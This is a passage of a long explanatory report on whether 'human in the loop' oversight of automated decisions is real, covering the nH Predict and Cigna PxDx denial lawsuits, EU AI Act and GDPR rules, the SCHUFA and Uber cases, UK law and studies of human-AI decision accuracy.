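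These figures cover people seeking admission to a nursing home, not people whose insurer stopped paying during a stay, so they don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict's discharge dates. Across the 19 insurers in the review, patients appealed only 18% of denials, and they may have chosen the strongest cases. The reversal rate for all 19 insurers was 95%, so naviHealth's was not unusual. But UnitedHealth says a physician had reviewed every case that naviHealth denied on medical grounds. If insurers reverse almost every denial that patients appeal, the physician's signature is weak evidence that the first review was careful.

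Sending a case to a doctor doesn't necessarily protect the patient. Until November 2023, naviHealth's frontline staff could not approve rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes, and had to pass those requests to a medical director. Two employees told Ross and Herman that the doctors almost always said no. NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases were medically complex, but also said it didn't know its own denial rates. Without those rates, a company would find it hard to notice if its doctors had begun rubber-stamping.

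Patients who won an appeal against the end of payment might gain only a few days. One former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately after a patient won, so that the review could start again. She said another denial followed "99.9% of the time". NaviHealth replied that an obstacle to going home, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, might have been resolved in the meantime, or that the company might disagree with the contractor's finding.

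### The case in Minnesota

The families of two dead UnitedHealthcare members filed the lawsuit on 14 November 2023, and other patients later joined. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

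The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and knew it was inaccurate. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* quotes their best-known claim, that the technology has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this on the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and by their own account only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The alleged rate therefore covers only a very small group of disputed denials, and nobody has shown that nine in ten of the algorithm's estimates are wrong.

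The first major ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (13 February 2025), dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Judge John Tunheim allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had promised members in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and the remaining claims depend on whether it kept that promise.

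Companies usually make claims about human control in speeches and marketing, where such claims are hard to enforce. UnitedHealth put a similar claim in a contract, so a court can examine whether it was true.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process before they sued. They allege that the process was futile because UnitedHealth issued new denials after successful appeals and paid the few claims that got close to a final ruling. He accepted these allegations as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead.

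UnitedHealth then asked to limit the evidence at first to the named plaintiffs' own denials, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether the doctors had targets too. It does not have to hand over the source code.

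In the same order, the court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the algorithm rather than to other changes naviHealth brought. The court did not decide whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

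The dispute was still at this preliminary stage in September 2026. On 1 September, a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other members, or who had made the decisions. One plaintiff, William Hull, had died in February, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026).

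### Cigna and the one-second denial

The dispute over PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna, is about how long doctors spent on each denial. According to Fierce Healthcare, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna used PxDx to systematically deny thousands of claims, sometimes in seconds. Patients sued, alleging that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint.

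Cigna is contesting the case. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them represent three million people.

Nobody can read a medical file in a second. A one-second review might be defensible if the only question were whether a billing code is on a list of covered treatments, but in that case the software has already checked the list and the doctor's approval adds nothing.

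The allegations against the two insurers call for different remedies. Cigna's doctors allegedly had no time to disagree with the system, so giving them ten minutes per case would help. NaviHealth's case managers allegedly had time but also had a reason not to disagree, because their employer measured them by how closely they matched the algorithm's estimates. More time would do little as long as their employer kept measuring them that way.

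### The five questions

1. Whom does the organisation name? A medical director, who is a licensed doctor, is responsible for each denial. UnitedHealth says it has identified the doctors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims. The two sides still dispute who decided, because a person can sign a decision that an estimate has largely settled. The EU's highest court has confronted a similar problem with credit scores.

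2. What can that person see? The medical director has the patient's records, the case manager's notes and the estimate. Patients may see much less. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents them in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself.

3. How much time does that person have? There is no public figure for naviHealth's doctors. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 during one week, and said it was "impossible" to process everything correctly and make all the required calls.

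4. Can that person stop the action? The case manager can approve more days, and the medical director can refuse to issue a denial. Both powers are real, but former case managers said they risked their jobs if they used theirs too often.

5. Who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong? Walter paid with her savings, and Millam's family faced a bill of almost $40,000 until a judge ruled in her favour. Lynch met the anger of patients' families over denials that she had no power to issue, which put her close to Elish's moral crumple zone. In Millam's case, UnitedHealthcare had to pay for the treatment it should have covered in the first place.

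## European law: when a human reviewer counts

The court in Minnesota can examine UnitedHealth's claim about its doctors because the company made that claim in a contract. European law regulates human review whether or not a company has promised it. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions in which no human takes part, so a company can benefit from showing that one did. A bank that refuses the €8,000 loan could be subject to both laws.

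### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas where such systems operate. Article 14 mainly requires the provider, the company that develops the system or places it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build controls into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or both.

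The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The bank examples here are invented.

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. The credit officer might need to know that the model has seen few self-employed applicants.

2. Remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a person to decide on.

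3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 480 is no use to the officer until she knows what it measures and how uncertain it is.

4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.

5. Intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. For a loan model, a control that holds back all refusal letters might be enough.

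Nothing on this list obliges a person to approve every decision, so the AI Act doesn't generally require a human in the loop in the strict sense. Article 14 requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For a loan model, a human on the loop might satisfy the article if she has the right information and controls.

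The AI Act's rule on automation bias is also limited. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that by focusing on providers, the law neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. The deployer largely controls the context, such as how a bank rewards its officers.

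### The deployer's part, and when it begins

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

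Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer. "Support" could include enough time, and "authority" could include protection from targets like naviHealth's, but the text mentions neither time nor targets. Banks can meet the monitoring duty just by following the internal-governance rules in financial services law.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that some teams point to an organisational chart to document their oversight and assume that is enough. A chart may name the credit officer and her manager, but it won't show whether she understands the model or has ever reversed a refusal.

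Neither article yet applies to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products under Annex I

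artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* confirms that these dates apply to the oversight article itself. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, adds that there is a grace period for some existing systems. The Omnibus did not change the sentence on competence, training, authority and support, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the consolidated text of 27 July. The first date still stood on 13 November 2026, when McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, gave companies until December 2027. The GDPR's rules, by contrast, already apply.

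### How a nominal reviewer could help a company

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), treats the right as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it.

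A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then protect the person's interests. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least give the person the right to have a human intervene, to put their case and to contest the decision.

A reviewer can enter the process before or after the decision, with very different legal effects. If the bank lets the system refuse the loan under one of the exceptions, a person may have to reconsider the case when the applicant asks. If a credit officer takes part before the refusal, the bank can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. If that argument succeeded, the bank would need no exception and would avoid the extra duty to give the applicant "meaningful information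 about the logic involved".

In Darapaneni and colleagues' hypothetical example, the reviewer spent at most 96 seconds on each proposal. If that were enough to put a decision outside Article 22, the bank could easily avoid a demanding set of duties by employing her, even if she never changed anything. It would also have a reason to exaggerate her role, a practice critics call humanwashing.

National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says that a nominal review, or routine approval of a system's recommendation, is unlikely to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It advises companies to check whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. It adds that hiring systems and other AI used in employment may count as high-risk under the AI Act even if a human formally makes the final decision. A company may therefore still be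 bound by Articles 14 and 26 of that Act even if its reviewer takes the decision outside Article 22.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The CJEU considered a related problem in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies lenders with credit information. SCHUFA places a person in a group with similar characteristics and calculates a score for the probability that she will, for example, repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA.

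OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

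In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU worked through Article 22's three conditions and rejected SCHUFA's view that only the lender made a decision to which the article could apply.

The first condition is that there must be a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the word, but the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the score met this condition whatever happened later at the bank. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with low scores "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that if the score plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit, calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22.

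The court was also worried about a gap in the law. If SCHUFA's score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not use Article 22 to make SCHUFA explain it. The bank could not explain it either, because a lender generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. By treating the score as a decision, the court gave her a claim against SCHUFA, which had that information.

The ruling did not ban credit scores. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, although the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one, since that law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. Not every score is a decision, either. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the score. The CJEU set no percentage and did not examine what anyone at the lender had done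 with OQ's file.

Under the judgment, a company with human reviewers needs evidence that they decide independently. Suppose a bank's officers confirm 98 of every 100 refusals that an outside agency's score suggests. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, the figure alone doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the files. But it would weaken the bank's case if it denied drawing strongly on the score. Notes in which officers had recorded their own view before seeing the score, as the EDPS suggests, would be much better evidence.

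The judgment's effect on a bank that uses its own model is less clear. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and a bank with its own model can't claim that another company holds the explanation. The court did not decide that case, but its reasoning about a determining role could still apply, because an officer can defer to her employer's score as easily as to SCHUFA's.

### Uber's human reviews

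The Dutch data protection authority has since tested Uber's account of its human reviewers and fined the company almost €825 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The system deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

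*Automated decisions*, from the French data protection authority (CNIL), reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's automated suspensions of drivers. Uber disagrees and said its policies included human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions* adds that Uber denied ever automating a permanent deactivation and said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

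The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can require human review before it permanently removes a driver and still let software suspend him first. Uber's defence is stronger on permanent deactivation, where the two sides disagree about the facts. It is weaker on temporary suspensions, because a review that begins after the driver has lost access to his account may let him work again but comes too late to stop him losing income.

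Uber had made a similar claim in an earlier Dutch case, brought on behalf of drivers who wanted to know how automation had contributed to their dismissal. It said that human teams had reviewed the decisions and that fuller disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Uber still had to explain the decisions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands: Uber fined €584,000*, the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to provide the transparency that a court order required.

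### The British test: "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

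The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament used the same test for law enforcement, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The definition makes it harder to rely on a nominal reviewer, but leaves open what "meaningful" requires.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), consulted on its interpretation from 31 March to 29 May. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision when this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data and factors behind the decision.

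The ICO expects a reviewer to apply these criteria every time. Occasional spot checks don't count, because some people's decisions would receive no check. Designing the system doesn't count either, and neither does typing in the data. The organisation should keep a record of what the human did. Applied to the loan refusal, the draft seems to lead to these results:

| What the bank does | Is human involvement meaningful? |
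|---|---|
| An officer assesses each file and can change the result before the letter goes out | Yes, if she meets the other criteria |
| An officer approves each refusal without reading the file | No |
| An officer watches a dashboard after the system has sent the letters | No, because she acts too late |
| A committee sets the cut-off and reviews overall refusal rates | No, because nobody considers the applicant |
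| An officer reads one refusal in six before the bank sends it | Only for the files she reads |

The ICO treats evaluating personal information to predict how someone will behave as a decision by the system. A loan model does this, which weakens any argument by the committee that it made the decision itself by choosing the cut-off. The ICO does accept that a system may simply apply a human's rule, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards.

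Under the ICO's test, much of what McKinsey calls "above the loop" would count as solely automated when it significantly affects a person. If reviewers check only a sample of such decisions, the rest would also count as solely automated, even though sampling may find more errors than a hurried look at every file. The test determines which rules apply to a decision, not which method of review works best.

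British law often allows companies to automate decisions openly. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that the UK, unlike the EU, now lets companies rely on their "legitimate interests" to make such decisions. They must tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest them, including human review. The law firm warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

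This approach reduces the incentive to employ a nominal reviewer, because a company gives up less by admitting that it has automated the decision. An applicant might prefer an honest automatic refusal with a proper appeal to a refusal that an officer approved in 96 seconds. But an appeal helps only people who know about it and have the time to use it. (In the American insurance cases, most patients never appealed.)

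In Britain, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the regulator's conclusion that employers would need a wider range of safeguards in recruitment than its evidence suggested they had.

The criteria could still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to issue final guidance in summer 2026. It also reports that a statutory code, which courts must take into account in relevant cases, was not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) confirms that the guidance will inform the code. In October the ICO began collecting evidence on AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection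 Law* (2026), the ICO suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions.

### Should the law rely on reviewers at all?

Ben Green, an American researcher on government uses of algorithms, doubts that it should. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and others require human input to be meaningful. All assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively.

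Green found that people show automation bias and are poor at judging when to override an algorithm. He argues that oversight policies therefore fail to prevent harm and also cause it, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable, give agencies a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies shift blame to the person overseeing the algorithm.

He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it through a democratic process. A job centre that promised its advisers would check an algorithm's results, for example, would have to show that they could do so.

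Green studied policies on government use of algorithms. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, although a regulator could demand the same evidence from it. His argument also concerns overall results, while the main case for keeping a legal duty of oversight concerns the individual. A model can pass every test before launch and still misread one applicant's payslip, and that applicant needs someone with the power to look at her file and correct the mistake.

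People can do this when they have independent knowledge, as the cancer doctors did when they rejected many of Watson's recommendations. A duty also gives staff something to cite when they ask their employer for training or time. If lawmakers dropped the duty without adopting Green's remedy, companies could stop paying for reviewers without having to prove anything. The drivers who complained about Uber had a case partly because the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement.

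These are good reasons to keep the duty, but they don't answer Green's objection that many overseers can't do the job. Lawmakers could address that objection by also requiring evidence that the oversight works. Green's own proposal allows human oversight that is supported by evidence. Article 14 could also be a basis for this requirement, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively".

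*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of checks, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that the credit officer has had training and has an override button. In an experiment, the bank might give her 200 old files, 20 of which contain refusals it knows to be wrong. If she reversed 16 of those 20 and only five of the 180 sound decisions, her review would be useful. If she reversed only three of the 20, she would be missing most of the mistakes despite her training. The bank has to count both kinds of error, because an officer who reversed every decision would catch all 20 mistakes. She might also be more careful than usual if she knew it was a test.

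### Does "we keep a human in the loop" protect a company?

In Europe, the statement alone gives a company very little protection. If a reviewer really makes the decision, it may fall outside Article 22, but the company needs evidence of what the reviewer does. The five questions indicate what evidence it would need. A high-risk system will still have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

1. Whom does the organisation name? Article 26 will require the deployer to assign oversight to actual people, but it doesn't say that the applicant must learn their names. McClune complains that nobody says who exactly the overseer is. A company could settle that with a register of its own.

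2. What can that person see? Article 14 expects her to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. A bank that buys a score without knowing how the agency calculated it, as lenders generally did with SCHUFA, would struggle to show that its officer could challenge the score.

3. How much time does that person have? None of these rules sets a minimum. The ICO's draft does require her to consider the relevant factors in every case, and the records it recommends could show that she had no time to do so.

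4. Can that person stop the action? European and British rules are clearest on this point. The overseer must be able to override the system, and under the ICO's draft she must act before the decision takes effect. A review after the suspension or the refusal letter is an appeal, which may be valuable but doesn't make the original decision a human one.

5. Who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong? The GDPR makes the organisation in charge of the data responsible for complying with its principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does, a duty the law calls "accountability". The Dutch authority fined Uber, not the people who ran its reviews. By Mills & Reeve's calculation, the fine is almost 2% of the company's worldwide turnover for 2025. It does not by itself repay drivers for the income they lost while their accounts were suspended.

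## The academic case for dropping the phrase

Under European and British law, what a reviewer does matters, whatever her employer calls her. Wilson and colleagues, at Swansea University and the University of Bristol, argue that the name "human in the loop" also does harm. In their May 2026 paper, "humanwashing", a term related to "greenwashing", means describing an AI system in the best possible light and leaving out its possible faults. They object to the phrase only for the decision systems now in use, which would include the bank's loan model.

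### The missing return path

Their argument starts from Sheridan's remotely operated machines, where the supervisor receives readings from the machine and sends instructions back to it. But someone a colleague "keeps in the loop" only receives information.

Wilson and colleagues then look for a return path in decision systems and don't find one. The bank's model, for example, might draw on the applicant's payslips, her account history and a credit agency's score. The refusal goes to the applicant, not back to her employer or the agency. "Loop" therefore describes the process poorly, and a reader can't tell from the word whether the credit officer controls the refusal or only hears about it. This lets a company take credit for giving the officer control when it only gives the officer information.

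Existing definitions don't help much. Wilson and colleagues quote one that requires human input "at some level", which they consider practically meaningless. They also describe an incentive to stay vague. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have gained by claiming human involvement.

The step about the return path is the weakest, because the lack of a loop doesn't prove a lack of control. An officer who can reverse a refusal before the letter goes out controls that decision, even if no information goes back to the sources of the data.

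A bank also has a loop if one looks at more than one application. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as "a cybernetic control loop", in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor the effect. A credit committee that sees too many defaults can raise the cut-off and find out over the following months whether defaults fell. The committee is in a loop much like the supervisor's, although business writers would place it above the loop. (Gaube and colleagues published in March, so they weren't replying to Wilson.)

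The distinction between information and control still holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on how the system is structured. If a bank sends an officer a list of yesterday's refusals, most people would say she is in the loop, even though she can't stop any of them.

### The use that Wilson and colleagues accept

The exception is interactive machine learning, in which a person's corrections improve the model. Researchers often meant this by "human in the loop", as *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) observed. But Wilson and colleagues say such systems are far from ready for consequential decisions. Deployed systems usually apply a model that has already finished training.

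AI agents make the two uses harder to keep apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions. In aviation the human had to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons she had to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning her responses trained the model. The user of an agent may now do all three when she clicks "approve". If she clicks without reading and a developer trains the next version on her approvals, her carelessness could affect how that version behaves. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a potential danger.

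Wilson and colleagues therefore tell readers to ask first whether a "human in the loop" helps to train the model or takes part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, readers should ask what effect the human has or is claimed to have, and whether any research supports the claim. If there is no evident effect, the company is probably humanwashing. This test will wrongly flag some honest companies that have good reviewers but never measured their effect, but a company that advertises a safeguard can reasonably be expected to know whether it works.

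### What experiments found

Wilson and colleagues support their case with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so the results bear directly on the usual business arrangement.

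The measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, overall, humans and AI working together did worse than whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval for the effect size −0.39 to −0.07). This is a strict comparison, because a company may not know beforehand whether the human or the AI would do better. The combination did much better than people working alone, with an effect size of +0.64.

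The results depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does, the combination fell short of the better performer by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it gained 0.19 on average. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, and only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from those tasks.

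Relative skill made a larger difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
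| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. When people identified birds, their errors evidently differed enough from the AI's for one to correct the other. In the hotel experiment, people overruled the AI in the wrong cases. Explanations from the AI and displays of its confidence made no significant difference on average.

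These results don't support the inference by Wilson and colleagues that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss of 0.54 is relative to the AI alone. In the same circumstances, people with AI beat people without it by 0.74, and in the hotel experiment people were 69% accurate with AI and 55% without it. A company that gave its staff a strong model would have improved on its old results, though by less than if it had let the model decide. To show that a better model makes the combination worse, researchers would have to compare similar people using a weaker and a stronger model.

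Their other inference is sound. Humans and AI have different strengths, but a company can't assume that putting them together will combine those strengths.

### A newer test with generative AI

By late 2026 the 2024 analysis was mainly of historical interest, since none of its experiments was later than June 2023 and most used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have now repeated it for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (26 October 2026). They found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

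| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure in the 2026 column rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Its confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what would happen at a particular bank. The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than companies were buying by 2026.

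AI agents did most of the work on *AutoAnalysis*. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the figures. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second agent, built on a different family of models, audited a random sample and largely agreed with the first, though the researchers acknowledge that both could make similar mistakes. The figures therefore warrant some caution until independent reviewers check more of them, but the agreement with the earlier manual analysis makes a large error in the overall pattern less likely.

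In newer research, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. The newer result is exploratory and doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement. But it suggests that a bank might try having a model check the arithmetic in an application while the officer phones about a gap in the applicant's employment, instead of having both make the lending decision.

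### Why lower accuracy doesn't settle the matter

A company may have reasons other than average accuracy to employ a reviewer. Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, including five that confuse the applicant with someone who is bankrupt. If an officer reviews the decisions, the bank gets 60 wrong, but only one is a case of mistaken identity. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. Whether the bank is better off depends on how much harm each type of error does, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

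The law article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists many roles that a human can have in an automated system, including correcting bias, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, providing accountability and adding friction. An accuracy experiment measures little of this. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves note in their 2024 paper that comparing a human-AI combination with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

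Accountability is a separate matter from accuracy. An officer who makes slightly more mistakes than the model may still be able to explain a refusal, and the bank may correct it and pay for the damage. A bank could also have an excellent combined error rate but nobody a refused applicant could ask for a reason. Li uses the term "accountability anchoring" for tasks in which a specific person must answer for the result as its author, not as its overseer. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) warns that inserting people into a decision doesn't by itself settle who is accountable and may open new gaps in responsibility.

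The meta-analyses are evidence against the common claim that adding a human reviewer automatically improves an AI system's decisions. They leave open whether anyone is accountable for those decisions.

Crootof and colleagues' list also includes "warm body" roles. In ordinary speech, a warm body is someone who fills a place regardless of ability, and "a warm body in the loop" would fairly describe the reviewer that critics of "human in the loop" have in mind.

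### Computers in the loop, AI in the loop

Some researchers have tried to repair the phrase by reversing it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) combined design ideas with proposals for how software teams, managers and industry-wide certification could make systems more reliable. According to Wilson and colleagues, he considered "the loop" a marginal place for people and preferred to put computers there, with people at the centre. In a later essay, *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) wanted "humans [to] steer AI" and warned that designs which put autonomy first increase the danger of hidden bias in decisions about mortgages, jobs and parole.

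*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses the reversal to separate two kinds of system. In a human-in-the-loop system, such as a video recommender, the AI decides what to show and people correct it. The paper's example of AI in the loop is a doctor who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The AI suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may reply that relieving acute pain is more important, or she may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. In both cases the doctor makes the decision, and she could treat the patient without the AI.

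The distinction affects how a company should test the system. Engineers can judge a recommender largely by its accuracy. For the doctor's assistant, Natarajan and colleagues want to know whether patients do better, and they consider it essential to remove parts of the system and see what changes. An AI that is right about diabetes 99% of the time adds nothing if the doctor always checks for it anyway.

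They also say the two kinds are usually nested. Checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined job that a machine can do with some human correction, but it is part of a diagnosis that a doctor should direct. In finance, they would let AI flag suspicious transactions for people to confirm, and leave the final investment strategy to a human adviser.

Wilson and colleagues find this distinction useful but reject the reversed metaphor. They argue that it still assumes the decision contains a loop, and that it reduces many differences to whether the human or the computer is at the centre. A designer also has to decide, for example, whether the AI gives its suggestion before or after the person has formed a view, whether it acts unless somebody stops it or waits for approval, and how much of the same information the person and the AI see.

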